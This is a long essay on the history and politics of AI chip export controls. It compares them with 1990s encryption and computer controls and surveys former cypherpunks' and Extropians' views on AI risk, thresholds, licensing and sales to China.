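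Another participant in that discussion thought a pause might do ten times as much good if it came later, once AI could help with the problems. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would make a later one more likely by "building the infrastructure and precedent for pausing". In 1994 Sandy Sandfort had opposed Clipper because he expected a first control to make the next one easier, whereas Dai expects the same effect from a pause and considers it an advantage.

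His comments there do not discuss chips, so his support for hardware controls is only an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because a pause lasting decades would have to be enforced, and it is hard to see who but governments could do that. One person who replied to him in the *Shortform* thread had believed since the early 1990s that no usefully long pause was feasible. That view resembles the futility argument, but it rests on what people will agree to do rather than on how easily anyone can copy a program.

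### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky changed his mind more dramatically than Dai did, but about AI. He was thirteen when the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, and he became prominent among the Extropians in the late 1990s as an enthusiast for superhuman AI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he used to argue on the list that self-improving AI could lead to a very rapid explosion of intelligence. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), initially to create such an AI.

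Yudkowsky soon decided that a superhuman AI would be dangerous unless someone worked out how to give it the right goals. According to Dai, the plan Yudkowsky passed on to the young field was to race to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. Dai says he argued against this from the beginning. The plan resembled the cypherpunks' strategy in that a small group of capable people would settle the matter with technology, without waiting for governments.

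Yudkowsky no longer believes that anyone can win such a race safely. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Yudkowsky answered in *Time* magazine that this was too little. "We need to shut it all down," he wrote (quoted in Reason 2023). He wanted governments to track every graphics processor sold, including AI chips, to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, suggests that no one should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring by international inspectors.

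Cypherpunks in 1993 would have rejected an official count of privately owned processors. But Yudkowsky is a weak example of a cypherpunk who recanted, since he was never known as one. His argument for state power rests on the claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A person could accept that claim, keep every cypherpunk belief about governments, and still prefer a bad government to extinction. But he gives people who reject the claim no other reason to trust officials with a list of chip owners. The libertarian magazine Reason criticized the open letter on different grounds, objecting that regulators would need nearly perfect foresight to know in advance which systems were safe. This was similar to More's earlier complaint about experts who try to manage an economy.

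Bostrom, a philosopher, also came from the Extropians' list. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risk to a wide audience. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he went further on state power than most advocates of chip controls. He argued that if some future technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, civilisation could survive only with much stronger global governance and policing that stopped people before they acted. He imagined everyone wearing a device that let monitors watch them.

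Bostrom acknowledged the danger that a bad government might inherit such a system, which had also worried Gilmore. His argument was conditional, and he did not recommend building the system immediately. He has since worried about excessive caution too, and told the magazine *UnHerd* in November 2023 that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He has moved a long way from the Extropians on surveillance but still shares their hopes for the technology.

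### Security, liability and competition

Szabo is the best comparison for Dai. Both studied computer science at the University of Washington, were interested in economics and security, and came up with similar ideas for digital money. But Szabo dismissed the whole subject of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-level abilities across the board. Dai quotes him as writing "We can only usefully ask computer security questions" and calling the rest "BS".

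Szabo's argument rests on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If they exist, no machine can break a cipher properly built on them, however clever it is and whatever its goals. Szabo reasoned that if programmers could make computers as secure against malicious software as ciphers are against codebreakers, the software's intelligence and goals would not matter. He pointed to researchers who thought this possible. Dai replied that their work was published in 2004 and was about Windows XP, and that eight years later malicious software was still getting past the defences of the latest systems.

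Szabo then added law as the other important thing to study. He wrote that millions of people had developed it over more than a thousand years, and that it had to deal daily with people who wanted different things, so no philosophy invented from scratch could compete. Others in the thread were unconvinced. A lawyer pointed out that a legislature can override almost any rule that judges have worked out. Another participant observed that laws restrain the weak more easily than the strong, and that enforcing them depends on the loyalty of police and soldiers. Szabo had in mind contract and property law, which is very different from export licensing, and he was writing ten years before the first chip controls, so his 2012 comments on AI risk don't establish what he would say about an export rule.

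Miller, a computer scientist who designs secure programming systems, takes AI risk more seriously but trusts similar remedies. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), he, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson argued for a world of many AIs and many human institutions that cooperate voluntarily and keep one another in check. They feared any single power strong enough to dominate the rest, whether a government or a machine, extending an old cypherpunk worry about tyranny to include AI.

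Hanson, an economist, has been the most consistent in his method. In 1994 he doubted that police wiretaps were worth the cost of keeping telephone networks easy to tap. When he debated Yudkowsky in 2008, he argued that AI would probably improve gradually across many companies, without one system suddenly leaving the rest behind. In 2023 he proposed making developers pay for harm their AI causes, with larger damages the more an accident resembled the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky fears. In both 1994 and 2023, he compared the cost of a control with its benefit and looked for something cheaper. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Hanson would charge heavily for smaller accidents of the same type, which works only if smaller accidents come first.

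### Metzger and More

Metzger has stayed closest to his 1990s position. He was an anarchist on the cypherpunks' list and now chairs the board of Alliance for the Future, according to its *About Us* page. The Washington non-profit was formed to oppose what it calls "escalating panic around AI". In its manifesto, it warns of a well-funded opposition able to "strangle AI in its crib" or limit it to a few well-connected elites. Cypherpunks had made much the same complaint about officials who wanted strong encryption for the government and weak encryption for everyone else.

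Metzger has changed his methods. Dai advised cypherpunks in 1995 to leave lobbying to others, but Metzger's group, the Alliance for the Future, lobbies. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (March 2025), submitted when the government asked for ideas on AI policy, argued that the United States must speed up AI development and that "permissionless" development was essential to the country's economy and security. May would have agreed that development should not require permission, but he had no interest in strengthening the American state.

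Someone who makes that appeal to national security can also oppose any licensing of American developers and still want to keep American chips from China, a combination that was rare in the 1990s dispute. Opposition to domestic AI regulation, from Metzger's group or anyone else, is therefore poor evidence of opposition to chip export controls.

More's objection is that delay also does harm. In 2004 he proposed a "proactionary principle", under which people who want to restrict a technology should count the harm done by the restriction as well as the harm it prevents. He applied the same reasoning on 9 January 2026 in an online debate with Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who had also been active on the Extropians' list. More argued that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help prevent this, so going without AGI is dangerous too.

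Bostrom had analysed this trade-off in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If the lives of all future people count, he calculated, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If only people who already exist count, speed matters far more, because a delay of a few decades would deprive most of them of any chance of a much longer life. More's argument is strongest on the second view, but it still depends on how likely AGI is to defeat ageing and how likely it is to kill the same people sooner. Members of the old list disagree enormously about both probabilities.

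Yudkowsky told the others that he wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war. The other participants preferred several imperfect layers of protection, such as vaccines against engineered diseases, to a single control that must never fail. Mindplex's reporter, who places himself in the pro-AI camp, mostly gives their replies as a group, so it is hard to tell how much of this Sandberg accepts. Vita-More said "We're not aligned" about the four of them, whom she described as good people who had known each other for decades.

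### The authors of the chip proposals

Think tanks and research institutes, rather than any of these ten, produced the detailed plans for controlling AI chips that American officials have been reading. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Saif Khan was writing about controls on chips and chip-making equipment by 2020. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Aarne also worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he and Asher Brass studied how to check a chip's location. At RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s, Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and several colleagues published a study of hardware mechanisms in 2024. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025)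 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. It recommends tighter security for AI chips.

Some of them are too young to have been cypherpunks. Wang was born in 1997, and Hendrycks only a few years earlier. The older authors are harder to rule out, because neither list published a full roll of its members and many cypherpunks posted under pseudonyms. But even if one of them had subscribed, it would matter little, because these authors made their names in research on AI, semiconductors and national security and had no public record of opposing encryption controls to renounce.

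The institutions are linked to the Extropians mainly through Oxford. Sandberg worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute there for most of its existence. Jason Matheny also worked at the institute before becoming founding director of CSET in 2019 and head of RAND in 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim studied computing power before moving to RAND, began as part of the institute. Another link is Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and later LessWrong. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the Extropians with a large influence on effective altruism and on the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. Both movements have supplied the AI safety community with staff and money.

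The list members who later wrote about AI risk mostly passed on the Extropians' expectation that machines would one day be far more intelligent than people. They passed on less of the Extropians' suspicion of regulators. A researcher who joined the field in 2018 could learn about the expectation of smarter machines from Bostrom's book without ever reading a post about the Clipper chip.

Dai, who has the best claim to have moved from crypto-anarchy to supporting an AI pause, stayed outside these institutions. In a LessWrong Q&A thread, a reader remarked that Dai had declined to become a research associate at MIRI and had apparently never joined a similar organisation. Dai did not dispute this, and explained that he had an independent income and that his family lived far from the main organisations and could not easily move. He influenced others through his posts, so his change of mind was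 largely separate from the think tanks' proposals.

Some people have also taken up cypherpunk ideas without having been on either list. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies cypherpunk values to AI in *d/acc* (2025). Some newer supporters of chip controls answer the older objections directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who became known on LessWrong, defends a scheme in which data centres are inspected and either the United States or China could halt the chips' work at any time. He separates the harm a regulation does to the thing it regulates from the harm done by enforcing it, which can include a general growth in government power. Gilmore and Sandfort mainly feared the enforcement. How much enforcement a chip control needs depends first on how many chips it covers and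 who owns them.

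## Choosing what to control and where to draw the line

An export control has to name what it restricts. It usually needs a threshold too, a measurable level above which an exporter must ask for a licence, because officials rarely want to stop every sale. The United States based its threshold on key length for encryption, calculating speed for the powerful computers of the 1990s, and a performance score for AI chips. A good threshold separates the products that worry officials from ordinary ones, and still does so a few years later. Key length and calculating speed both failed that test within a decade.

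### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

An attacker who tries every key in turn, a method called brute force, finds the right one about halfway through on average. That takes about 550 billion attempts for a 40-bit key and 65,536 times as many for a 56-bit key. Key length suited regulators because it is a whole number that a manufacturer can state on a form. It also determines how much work an eavesdropper must do, provided the cipher has no hidden flaw.

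Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that strong encryption with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than weak encryption with a 40-bit key. Breaking a key of fixed length also gets cheaper every year. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, as they assumed, a key loses one bit of protection in that time.

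In July 1995 Hal Finney challenged readers of the cypherpunks' list to break a recorded web session protected by the 40-bit encryption that American rules allowed Netscape to export. Two teams broke it almost simultaneously in August. More contests followed, many set by RSA Data Security, and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University collected the results. The table draws on Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* and on announcements by some of the people who broke the keys.

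| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | 112 workstations | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Computers of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer | Under 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 idle university workstations | 3.5 hours |
| Early 1997 | 48 bits | Up to 5,000 computers | 13 days |
| Spring 1997 | 56 bits | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days |
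| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One machine built for under $250,000 | 56 hours |

Netscape had said that breaking a session would take at least $10,000 of computing time. Golombek (1996), *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*, forwarded the cypherpunks a press release that put the cost at $584. The computer's makers, who had a commercial interest in the result, got this figure by spreading the machine's price over three years and charging for the 7.7 days an average search would take. A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, reported in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) that he had decrypted a message, "This is why you should use a longer key," using machines the university already owned.

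The EFF built the 1998 machine to refute officials who said that breaking a 56-bit key would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. It found the key after searching only a quarter of the possibilities; an average search would have taken nearly five days. At 88 billion keys a second, it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The EFF published the complete design in a printed book because exporting the same information electronically might have been a crime.

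Raising the limit a little would not have solved the problem. Officials wanted foreigners to use keys that the NSA could break, but they did not want to help thieves rob foreign banks. A brute-force search can be split evenly among machines, so doubling the hardware halves the time. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a company with $10 million to spend on custom chips could find a 56-bit key in six minutes, and that an intelligence agency with $300 million could do it in 12 seconds. Adding five bits to the key would cancel the agency's thirtyfold advantage in speed, because 2^5 is 32. Only key lengths within a range of about five bits could therefore have stopped the company without stopping the agency, and that range moved up by one bit every 18 months.

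### Computers measured in MTOPS

The same administration also restricted exports of powerful computers, which can help to design weapons and break codes. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers and set a speed limit for each. Tier 3 held countries that might pose security risks, including China, India and Russia. Congress later asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to study sales to these countries. According to GAO (1998), the computers it studied ran at between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS.

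Ordinary machines soon reached those speeds. In October 2000 the Commerce Department announced that the level at which exporters had to give advance notice of a Tier 3 sale would rise from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS the following February. It said in the Federal Register (2000) that 28,000 was now "a realistic and enforceable control level" because so many computers of that speed were on sale. Before the increase took effect, President Clinton announced another change, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put into force. It set the ceiling for exporting to Tier 3 without an individual licence at 85,000 MTOPS. A year later President Bush raised the ceiling to 190,000, about 27 times the top of the range that GAO had studied in 1998.

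If officials kept the limit where it was, they would soon be requiring export licenses for office computers, a prospect Apple mocked in a 1999 commercial that showed tanks surrounding a Mac. If they raised it, they would allow exports of machines they had recently called dangerous, although the weapons those machines could help design were no less dangerous than before. In August 2002, GAO complained that the government's case for the latest increase focused on whether such computers were available, and asked for a more thorough analysis.

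Buyers could also get round the limit by linking weaker machines. A programmer divides a calculation into parts, runs each part on a separate computer, and has the computers exchange results over a network. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the whole system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones into something faster than the rules allowed. The volunteers who broke 56-bit keys had used the same method. It suited their task unusually well because each computer could test its batch of keys without data from the others. But simulating the weather or an explosion requires constant exchanges, so a cluster with slow connections spends much of its time waiting.

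The department replaced MTOPS in April 2006 with a new formula, adjusted peak performance, which the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) set out. James Lewis, a critic of the present chip controls, thinks officials should have learned more from the episode than to change the formula. His *H200* lists the computer restrictions among a series of failures that includes controls on encryption, satellites and drones. He argues that AI chip controls will follow the same course, because buyers will again combine weaker chips and officials will again have to keep revising the threshold.

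### AI chips and TPP

US rules rate an AI chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022 and 2023, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting the chip's speed on numbers of a different length. The H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but each counts for half as much, so its TPP is the same.

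Under the rule BIS issued in October 2023, a data-centre chip generally needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The October 2022 rule had applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the H100's connections, left its arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. BIS responded by dropping the connection test from the 2023 rule.

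BIS also tried to prevent a repeat of the clusters, since a buyer might replace one big chip with several small ones, each under 4,800 TPP. It therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. The H100's density is about 19, so a chip a quarter of its size would still need a licence. The November 2026 rule on data centres sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, for a whole site.

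Companies still design products to fit just under the line. Nvidia's H20, made for China after the 2023 rule, did about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100, but the formula doesn't prevent a customer from buying seven to compensate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists preventing this among the abilities that chip controls assume but do not provide. Seven weak chips do need more space, electricity and connections than one strong one, and they lose time exchanging results. They are also harder to get than the weaker machines of the MTOPS years, which were cheap and on sale everywhere, because even the worst of the weaker AI chips are scarce industrial equipment.

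### Why regulators chose chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI through its hardware. It compares compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern.

- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone switches on the cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Someone could hide one underground, but it would be difficult.
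- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. A published algorithm can be copied for nothing. The example they give is the government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Nobody can measure a researcher's talent so neatly.
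- **Made by few firms.** Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

Encryption software had only one of these properties, a key length that officials could measure. Computers in 1996 had the properties to some degree, but many companies made computers and millions of customers bought them. AI chips are much rarer. Sastry and colleagues estimated that roughly one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end data-centre chip. They recommended leaving consumer hardware alone, which would ease much of the fear that compute controls require monitoring everybody's laptop. Consumer and data-centre chips can't be separated perfectly, because gaming chips do similar arithmetic. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2023 exceeded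 4,800 TPP, and the company made a slightly slower one for China.

A decade before the first chip controls, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern noticed how few factories they would have to cover. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern asked whether governments could delay the emulation of human brains on computers by holding back progress in hardware. Gwern concluded that states probably could and terrorists could not, but did not argue that states should.

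The evidence was mostly about chip factories. Twenty companies could manufacture chips at an old standard of miniaturisation, but only five could at the newest standard in 2012. A factory that cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 cost $5 billion by 2010, and Gwern expected the rising cost to drive out more firms. A secret factory would be hard to run because it would need large amounts of power and very pure water. Small accidents also had large effects. In December 2010, a power interruption of about 0.07 seconds at one Toshiba plant cut world production of a common type of memory chip by an estimated 7.5 per cent for the quarter.

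Gwern was thinking of a world government, or a coalition, that slowed progress for everyone. Export controls are meant to slow it only for some countries, so enforcers have to track each chip after it leaves the factory. Having few factories helps less with that. The controls may also have failed at the factory itself. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry warn that TSMC, the industry's most important manufacturer, may have made millions of restricted AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei despite the rules.

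### Harm to people who never chose the technology

A government needs more than the ability to control chips to justify doing so. The usual moral argument for treating chips differently from encryption is that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a dangerous AI system could injure people who never used it or agreed to its existence.

Sastry and colleagues explain why this might justify acting in advance. Governments normally let people sell a product and then fine or sue those who cause harm with it. That works if someone can find the culprit and the culprit can pay. With a very capable AI model, both conditions might fail. Training takes thousands of chips, but running a copy takes few, so once thieves steal a model or a company publishes it, nobody can find all the copies. If one of them helped someone design a new pathogen, the design could spread too, and no company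 could compensate the victims of a pandemic. A regulator could reliably intervene only before or during training, when the developer still needs a large and visible data centre. Sastry and colleagues recommend keeping compute controls for risks of this size, since the controls are blunt and could give governments too much power.

Encryption could hurt bystanders too. In Freeh's example, a kidnapper encrypts the file that would save the victim, and May expected anonymous markets in contract killing. But someone must still commit these crimes in person, which gives the police other ways to catch them, and the number of victims is limited. Encryption controls also harmed people who had no say in American policy, such as customers abroad who typed their card numbers into browsers limited to 40-bit encryption.

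The difference is real, but the argument depends on the premise that systems trained on large amounts of compute could cause irreversible harm on a vast scale. Nobody has established this in the way that Goldberg established the weakness of 40-bit keys. Supporters of controls reply that waiting for proof would mean waiting for the disaster. Freeh also relied on a forecast, though of much smaller harms.

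Compute is also an imprecise guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A similar specialised model might help someone make a biological weapon while staying far below a threshold meant for chatbots. Sastry and colleagues also describe researchers who used a single chip and $200 to remove the safety training from a model that Meta had published.

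A larger difficulty is that the argument from harm applies to American developers as much as to foreign ones. A pathogen would kill the same people whether a model trained in Shanghai or in California had helped to design it. Taken alone, the argument supports rules for everyone who trains very large models, whereas an export control leaves American companies free to train them. To justify an export control, a supporter has to add that certain governments would be more reckless or more hostile with the technology, or that fewer competitors would make the race slower and more careful. Both claims are about politics, and someone could reject them while accepting everything Sastry and colleagues say about chips.

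### Efficiency gains

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model at least as capable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of GPT-4's total. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

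A sixfold fall in 21 months means halving about every eight months. Training GPT-4 in three months would have occupied roughly 8,700 H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. After ten more halvings, which would take a little under seven years at that rate, a single server with eight or nine chips could do the same training in three months. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, and the count leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, but the direction is not in dispute.

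Sastry and colleagues answer that whoever has the most chips benefits from the same discoveries and can still train the best model. That is a good answer if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but a weaker one if the aim is to prevent harm, because a model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous after better ones appear. For the second aim, chip controls can only delay the day when many people have such a model. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and say that society should use the delay to build defences with the more powerful systems it can still govern. The officials who restricted encryption also said they were trying to gain time, though they had no comparable plan for using it.

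### Distributed training

Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites, as the code-breakers did with their key searches. Training is much harder to divide than a key search because the chips must keep exchanging results. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 300 times fewer than GPT-4 took. In May 2025 it used a similar network to improve a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant machines because each can work on its own attempts for a while before sending back results.

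Such methods threaten some controls more than others. They would make it harder to find a forbidden training run by looking for a giant data centre, and Ansari notes that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when a customer divides the work among several cloud companies. Export controls would be less affected, because a country left with too few chips would still have too few however it arranged them, unless it could use large numbers of uncontrolled gaming chips.

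### Chinese chip production

The American threshold would matter little to China if China could make enough good AI chips itself. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The American company xAI already had about that many Nvidia chips at one site in Memphis. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

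Huawei has also revived the method that defeated MTOPS. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in April 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with very fast connections. It performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, some 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's rival 72-chip system, but uses roughly four times the electricity. China can generate plenty of electricity, so Huawei is limited by how many chips it can get.

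Galeev and Sastry doubt that the Cold War is a reassuring precedent. For 45 years the United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet Union, whose own computers rarely sold even in Eastern Europe. China, by contrast, has a large export market, controls minerals that chipmakers need, and has recruited engineers from TSMC and ASML. Ansari expects a few firms to dominate chipmaking for about as long as it would take to develop and install the more ambitious hardware controls, roughly five to eight years. In 2000, officials considered a threshold for computers unrealistic once buyers could easily get the same performance elsewhere. According to Kessler's figures, Chinese buyers of AI chips could not do so in 2025.

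## Licensing chip exports and measuring the result

If a chip exceeds the threshold, the exporter can sell it only if officials approve a license application. Since 2022, officials have changed how they review these applications more often than they have changed the threshold.

### From application to delivery

Suppose a company wants to sell a thousand controlled chips to a data centre in Shanghai. According to the National Law Review, the company's application must give the chips' specifications, quantity and value, who will receive them, who owns those firms and what they do, and how the buyer will use the chips. The company attaches documents such as contracts and data sheets, and often a certificate signed by the buyer.

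The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the next steps. BIS has nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, ask for more information, or refer the case to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend a decision, and BIS treats silence as consent. If the departments disagree, the chair of a joint committee decides. A department that loses can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President.

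Officials must decide a license application or send it to the President within 90 days, a month less than in the mid-1990s. The limit excludes time the applicant spends answering questions or negotiating conditions, and usually time officials spend checking abroad that the buyer is real and reliable. If the buyer's government prevents the check, officials take that into account.

A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice, but revocation doesn't recover chips that have already reached China.

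The regulations also set the policy for reviewing license applications. Officials normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review has them weigh each one without that presumption. By changing the review policy, BIS can open or close a market worth billions of dollars without changing the threshold.

### From 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for most sales of advanced chips to China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world and to more than 40 other countries, because buyers there might resell chips to China. BIS treated most applications for those countries more leniently.

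The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further. The United States and 18 close partners could have bought chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have stayed shut out. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, could each have bought up to 790 million TPP of chips for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders would not have counted toward that limit, and companies that met strict security standards could have exceeded it.

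The ceilings were meant to stop resale and keep most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were to take effect, the Trump administration gave in to protests and said it would not enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the scheme this November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the scheme "has never been enforced". There is therefore no evidence from practice on whether national ceilings would have worked.

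The November rule restored part of the idea on a smaller scale. It requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, but exempts American-owned companies there if the exporter files reports. Morrison Foerster point out that it also deleted the list entry for AI model weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, as with 1990s encryption software, so deleting the entry leaves a regime that covers mostly physical goods.

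BIS made these changes by regulation, and a 2018 law lets it do so without asking for public comment first. The November rule took effect the day it appeared, and the public had 60 days afterwards to comment. Daniel Bernstein's 1990s complaint about officials who make up their own rules also applies here.

### The H20 and H200 sales

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the 2023 rule. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when BIS began to require a licence for the chip. The US government relented in July, but by then the Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it restricted H20 imports.

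In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and matches its arithmetic speed, which is more than six times the H20's. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for China, and argued that controls should stay because Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, took the opposite view in a bureau press release, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Software companies had made a similar case for exporting encryption.

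The January 2026 rule moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. Besides the cap on volume, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users based in China, Russia or six other countries, or owned from there.

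The laboratory test also makes it possible to tax the sale. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that chips shipped to China directly from abroad still face a presumption of denial. To avoid that presumption, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first, where they incur a 25 per cent import duty, which the Constitution allows even though it forbids taxes on exports.

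Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to export more than 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to figures a House committee released on 19 November. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that 272,000 of these were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. McGuire questioned whether officials had seriously reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressed his staff to move faster. The Commerce Department answers that applicants must meet extra security requirements before it will consider them case by case.

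Few of the approved chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Beijing also required import licences, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that it let in the first deliveries only in August and made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, and she gave no reason for the change.

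AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also repeats a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That is hard to reconcile with Kress's figure, because even at an assumed low price of $20,000 each, the chips would have cost $12 billion.

### Why some safety advocates want licensing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known industry case for chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. DeepSeek had just released models that rivalled American ones at low cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that costs had been falling quickly for everyone and that developers spend the savings on training better models. He expected that building AI better than nearly all people at nearly everything would take millions of chips, and thought China could smuggle tens of thousands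 but probably not millions. He argued that controls, if they held, might give the United States and its allies a lasting lead, and that otherwise China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and get ahead. He said he did not want to deny Chinese people the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

That argument is about power, and Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei connected chip controls to safety more explicitly. He argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He also feared that an autocracy could use powerful AI to watch and control its own population.

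*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, starts from the threat of terrorism. It compares AI chips to enriched uranium and argues that governments should know where the high-end ones are, to keep them from people who would use them to build weapons. China has as much reason as the United States to want this. The paper also argues against seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, because a rival state that saw one coming would have reason to sabotage the project.

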